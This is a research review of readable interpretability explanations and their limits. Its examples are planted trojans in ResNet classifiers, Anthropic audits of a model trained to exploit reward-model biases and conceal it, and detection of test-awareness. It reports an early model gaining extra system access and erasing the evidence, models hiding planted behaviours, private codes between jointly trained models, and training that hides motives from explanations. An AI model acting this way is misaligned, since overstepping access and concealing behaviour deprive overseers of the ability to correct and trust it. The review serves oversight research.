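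### Reliance and removal

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* describes these systems, which produce readable explanations, as common in audits before release. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, their descriptions revealed cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. When an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra access to a computer system and then removed the evidence, the descriptions presented this cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection.

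However, these examples come from one company, and using explanations doesn't mean depending on them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) states that its researchers try to corroborate what they read by independent methods before fully trusting it. Computation also limits reliance. Each description takes hundreds of tokens to write, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

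The best supported of the four premises is that readability constraints remove some of what a network uses. Smoothness penalties suppress fine patterns by design, and the relabelling experiment showed that networks learn from patterns people cannot see. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a direct measurement for text. For the last 50 rounds of training, a language model judge rewarded descriptions whose claims fitted the input text and what might follow it. The claims became more accurate, but the descriptions mentioned concepts that researchers had injected into the activations less often. This is probably because injected concepts do not appear in the text, so descriptions that mention them look false to the judge. The same could happen with a model's unspoken thoughts, which might not appear in the text either.

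When the researchers applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. One description had named several musical genres and an American city, but later mentioned a "music listing involving release or artist context".

Some omissions have causes other than a constraint. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* found that reconstructions from a public autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B depended on only about 2% of the specific claims in its descriptions. The paper attributes this mainly to the activations, which seem to contain the gist of a text but few of its details.

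### Planted flaws in image classifiers

To test whether readable explanations miss important things, researchers need flaws whose causes they already know. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 such flaws in a ResNet50. Each flaw, which they call a trojan, makes the network give a chosen wrong answer when an image contains a specific trigger. For each one, they altered or relabelled between one in 3,000 and one in 1,500 of the training images. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points. They used three types of trigger.

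| Type of trigger | Example | Wrong answer | How often it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small picture pasted into the image | Smiley face | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| A style applied to the whole image | Elephant skin | Ice cream | 100% |
| An object that occurs in the photograph | Fork | Cicada | 30.8% |

Nine synthesis methods then produced ten pictures for each flaw, without access to any image containing the trigger. For each method, 100 people looked at the pictures and picked the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods.

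No single method led people to the right trigger more than half the time on average. Methods with stronger priors mostly did better. The Fourier method, which has a weak hand-designed prior, showed no convincing sign of success. The best performers included two methods that search with an image generator and one, SNAFUE, that looks for real image patches with the same effect. A method that generates the image from pixel coordinates with a small network, which favours smooth shapes, also did well. Showing people the results from all the methods together gave the highest score, but not by a significant margin.

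The benchmark favours strong priors because Casper and colleagues chose triggers that the public would easily recognize. For this reason, *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, the call for entries to a follow-up contest, predicted that highly regularized images would be useful. The results therefore support using strong priors to find flaws that people can name. They provide little evidence about patterns that people cannot recognize, because the survey could not have included such patterns as options.

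None of the methods was generally successful with the style triggers. Some methods may have failed because they search for a small patch or smooth away texture, whereas a style changes the texture of the whole image. People may also have trouble recognizing a style from a synthetic picture of it.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a contest in which other researchers tried to beat the best earlier score of 49%. Contestants also had to identify four secret triggers by any method. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* gives the final ranking.

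| Entry | Where its readability comes from | Rank | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | An image generator | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| FEUD | A diffusion model and captions | 2 | 3 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | A list of words | 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Light penalties on pixels | 4 | 3 of 4 |
| SNAFUE | Real image patches | Not ranked | 1 of 4 |

A generator set the new record, and Prototype Generation, the method with the weakest prior, finished last. But Prototype Generation found as many secret triggers as the diffusion entry, and more than the contestant who used real patches. Its developers had kept the prior weak to avoid images that look sensible but misrepresent the network. They attribute its low rank partly to the search, which tends to bring out the ordinary features of a class instead of a planted trigger.

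RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs, the only two entries that found all four secret triggers, also had an advantage unrelated to their priors, because they compared the flawed network with a clean one. *TextCAVs* (2024) uses an image-and-text model to turn words into directions in a network's activations. For the contest, its developer listed the words that affected the flawed network much more than the clean one. An overseer often has no clean copy to use for this comparison.

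In the 2023 study, Casper and colleagues used a generator to create synthetic patches meant to make a ResNet-18 mistake clothing for traffic objects, such as a street sign. Most of these patches fooled the network on more than half of the photographs. The researchers then searched 265,457 natural patches for ones that produced similar activations, and selected 1,000. Only one of these worked on at least half of the photographs. Someone who described a synthetic patch by the natural thing it resembles would therefore greatly overestimate that thing's effect. The synthetic patches must have contained something else that mattered, although it could have been a visible combination of shape and colour rather than a hidden pattern.

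Together with adversarial examples and the omitted hints, this is fair evidence that what readable explanations leave out can change a network's answers. But in every case, researchers planted the cause or attacked the network on purpose. In none did a readability constraint hide a flaw that later did harm in ordinary use. Casper and colleagues point out that interpretability tools of any kind have rarely found previously unknown bugs, so there are few real cases to learn from.

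### Do other checks fill the gap?

The premise that other checks are unreliable has the weakest support, although some checks do fail. A test set cannot reveal a trigger that it does not contain. Casper and colleagues also tried 16 methods that mark the important pixels in an image. Even when the images contained the trigger, most of the methods marked it little better than a simple edge detector did.

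Other checks work well, sometimes better than readable explanations. Linear probes detected the influence of hints that no description mentioned. *AuditBench* (2026) tested auditing tools on 56 language models with planted behaviours that the models deny when asked, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. An auditing agent did best with tools that use only the audited model's inputs and outputs, especially those in which other models write many varied prompts for the agent. Tools that examine the audited model's internals helped in some cases.

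However, the audits' success depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Behaviours learned from written documents were easier to uncover than those learned from demonstrations, and training the models more thoroughly not to confess made the audits harder. The reliability of other checks therefore varies, and none of these studies measured how often those checks catch what a readability constraint removes.

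### What audits with readable descriptions have found

The best evidence that readable explanations help comes from Anthropic's audits. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Researchers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded if it established that the model had learned about the biases and was exploiting them.

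According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time when they could read descriptions of the model's activations, and less than 3% of the time when they could not, even with other interpretability tools. The descriptions also helped agents that could search all the training data, but not agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the invented study. Those agents often found the study almost immediately.

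A success rate of 13% is low for one audit but more useful over several. If runs succeed independently, ten of them would include at least one success

1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 75%

of the time, compared with at most 26% at a rate of 3%. The overseer would still have to recognize the correct report among the wrong ones.

Some choices in the test's design favoured the descriptions. The researchers took activations from a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions of a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the motive behind them, and an auditor looking for an unknown motive would not know which layer to read. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the altered model, so it had learned about the invented study too. This matters little for discovering what the model knows, but it makes it unclear whether the motive was active when the model gave a particular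 answer. Anthropic calls the test a toy model and interprets the result cautiously.

Another use is to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. If it does, it may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response by Claude Opus 4.6, and counted the response as test-aware if any description referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they counted more than 5% of responses as test-aware. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its own text. The share of test-aware responses was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and below 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

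A response counts as aware if any of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, so the measure is sensitive to errors. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, about 5% of responses would count as aware, since 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. The comparison with ordinary conversations rules out errors that are equally common in both settings, but the verbalizer could still simply be associating exam-style wording with tests.

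Two further checks bear on this possibility. In the first, the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all of them, although several differences were within the noise. A verbalizer that reacted only to exam-style wording would produce the same result, because the rewriting removes that wording. The second check is more informative because it left the prompts unchanged. The researchers took the difference between the model's activations for a prompt that announced a test and for a matched prompt that did not, and added this direction to the activations or subtracted it. On all six evaluations they tried, adding it raised measured awareness and subtracting it lowered it.

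The descriptions therefore respond to something in the activations related to tests. Nobody can directly observe whether the unaltered model had concluded that it was being tested, and the checks do not establish that such a conclusion changed its behaviour. The measure also misses cases, since in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test.

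An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and descriptions of its activations had referred to Russian long before the reply, even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They later found such examples, which supported the descriptions with evidence from outside the activations. A description that only summarized the English message would not have led them to these examples.

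Anthropic carried out all these checks on its own models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, by a fellow and a staff member at the company, used a public model, Qwen3-8B, and questions with known answers. The model identified writers' native languages, their age groups and the periods of books more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the texts, for nearly all of 32 ways of asking. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the texts alone, so an overseer with a stronger model might gain little from the descriptions.

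Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no benefit for behaviour that nobody had planted. They searched real user conversations for odd behaviour and edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30. An agent then had to predict from the original transcript whether a given edit would change the behaviour.

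Natural language autoencoders, activation oracles and sparse autoencoders all failed to improve the agent's predictions. The result was the same with agents from three companies, and after another model spent a night optimizing how the agent used each tool. The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that worked. Some descriptions helped the agent and others misled it. A description can help an auditor think of a hidden motive without helping anyone predict what a model will do.

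### Systems that meet only natural inputs

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* defends natural-image priors on the grounds that people can inspect natural images directly and that the network learned to represent such images. If a system only ever receives natural images, patterns that do not occur in them cannot affect its behaviour, so an explanation loses nothing by leaving those patterns out. This is a good defence for systems with tightly controlled inputs, such as a program that grades fruit on a conveyor belt under fixed lighting.

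It is weaker when rare inputs are costly. Suppose a system processes ten million images a day and a certain pattern occurs in one in a million. The system will meet the pattern about ten times a day. If each of those images causes an error that costs 10,000 times as much as an ordinary error, and ordinary errors occur in one image in 1,000, the expected costs per image are

rare pattern: 0.000001 × 10,000 = 0.01

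ordinary errors: 0.001 × 1 = 0.001.

The rare pattern does ten times as much damage, but it may hardly appear in the explanation. A natural prior weighs images by how common they are and how strongly they activate the unit, regardless of how much damage the pattern does.

The defence also fails when someone chooses the inputs deliberately, because an attacker who knows about a trigger can put it in every image, however rare it is in nature. The network with 12 planted flaws behaved almost normally on ordinary photographs, so an explanation based only on those would probably not show the smiley face.

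The evidence about text written by other models is indirect. AI systems now read a great deal of this text, and a prior learned from human writing may misjudge what it means to them. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* trained small verbalizers and reconstructors together on synthetic texts. In all five runs with standard training, they developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor relied on. A separately trained reconstructor relied on 8–23% of these coded claims, compared with 53–89% for the jointly trained ones. Fluent sentences can therefore carry information between two models that an outsider misses. However, these models were trained together towards a shared score, unlike most systems that exchange text.

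*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* allows for other priors where natural images do not fit. Researchers could train a prior on the messages that AI systems send each other. It would suit those inputs better, but if the messages are hard for people to read, the explanations will be too.

### Combining explanations

One remedy is to vary the strength of the constraint and show every result. In the eight-pixel example, someone who saw the results for λ = 0, 1 and 4 side by side would not mistake the unit for a pure edge detector. The fluent-prompt search in language models already does this. It requires little more than extra computing and reading time. However, the planted-flaw study gives only slight evidence that people benefit from seeing more results, because the advantage of combining all nine methods was not significant.

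Researchers can also change the summaries that make the explanations readable. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* retrains an autoencoder from altered summaries, including some to which Claude has added many expressions of love for Carthage. If Carthage still appeared in descriptions of unrelated texts after joint training, it would have to come from the summaries. Comparisons like this show what one set of summaries adds to the explanations, but they cannot recover anything that every version leaves out.

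Another remedy is to show a constrained explanation beside an unconstrained one. Suppose the most activating natural image shows fur and gives an activation of 2, while a patch of static gives 6. The gap shows the overseer that "fur" is an incomplete explanation. But gradient ascent can use noise to push most units far above their ordinary range, so the overseer would see such gaps constantly. Testing the static on other networks would at least filter out effects specific to one network.

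For language models, a linear probe can serve as the unconstrained explanation, since it reads the activation without having to produce fluent text. It detects only what it was built to detect, so someone has to suspect a problem first. The retraining proposed in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* makes such probes more reliable. In a version of Pythia with 160 million parameters, a new probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the retraining. The retraining also protects only content that someone chose beforehand.

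Testing an explanation by intervention is the most useful remedy, because the result does not depend on how convincing the explanation is. Casper and colleagues pasted real pictures of cats into photographs of photocopiers and found that the network then mistook some of the photocopiers for printers. Renaming the parameters in the script tested an explanation of Gemma's error in the same way. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a complete investigation at one to two dollars.

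An intervention shows that the named cause matters, but there may be others. The overseer should check how much of the behavior remains once that cause is removed. Renaming the parameters left one error in 30 answers, so little remained to explain. If it had left 15, the parameter names would have been only part of the cause. This check still misses any trigger absent from every input tested, so interventions work best alongside a search that can produce unnatural inputs.

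### Training a model on its own explanations

Developers may be tempted to penalize a model whenever its explanations reveal something bad. The penalty disappears whether the model stops doing the bad thing or its activations merely change so that the explanation no longer mentions it.

Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden motive. Descriptions reveal the motive in 60% of those models and wrongly report a motive in 5% of the others. The developer trains every flagged model until its description is clean. This training removes the motive in a third of the flagged models that had one, and changes only the description in the other two thirds.

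| | Before this training | After this training |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a hidden motive | 10% | 8% |
| Hidden motive among models with clean descriptions | 4.5% | 8% |
| Hidden motive among flagged models | 57% | No models are flagged |

The training removed some hidden motives, but it also made clean descriptions uninformative to the overseer. Before the training, a clean description lowered the estimated risk by more than half.

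Experiments in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* suggest that this concern is realistic. One experiment trained a small target model to bring its activations closer to their own reconstructions. The explanations matched the activations better because the activations had lost content that probes could previously read, yet the model predicted text as well as before. In another experiment, an adversary edited false explanations to raise their reconstruction score, which removed about 87% of the score's penalty for falsehood. The adversary edited the text and not the model, but the result shows how poorly the score detects false explanations that have been optimized against it. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* raises the same concern about rewarding models for harmless-looking descriptions.

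Fixing a problem that an explanation revealed is much safer than rewarding particular descriptions. When Anthropic's researchers used descriptions to find the mistranslated training examples, they could correct the examples without rewarding any description. A developer who trains many versions of a model and always keeps the one with the cleanest descriptions still creates some selection pressure for clean descriptions. Reserving one kind of explanation for the final audit, and never using it to train or choose models, would limit this pressure.

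An oversight tool that is kept out of the model's training still needs maintenance. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* found that the accuracy of probes fell to near chance within 1,500 more steps of ordinary training, although the information was still in the activations. Fitting a simple map between the old and new activations restored the probes without labels, so overseers can keep such a tool working without using its results to reward the model.
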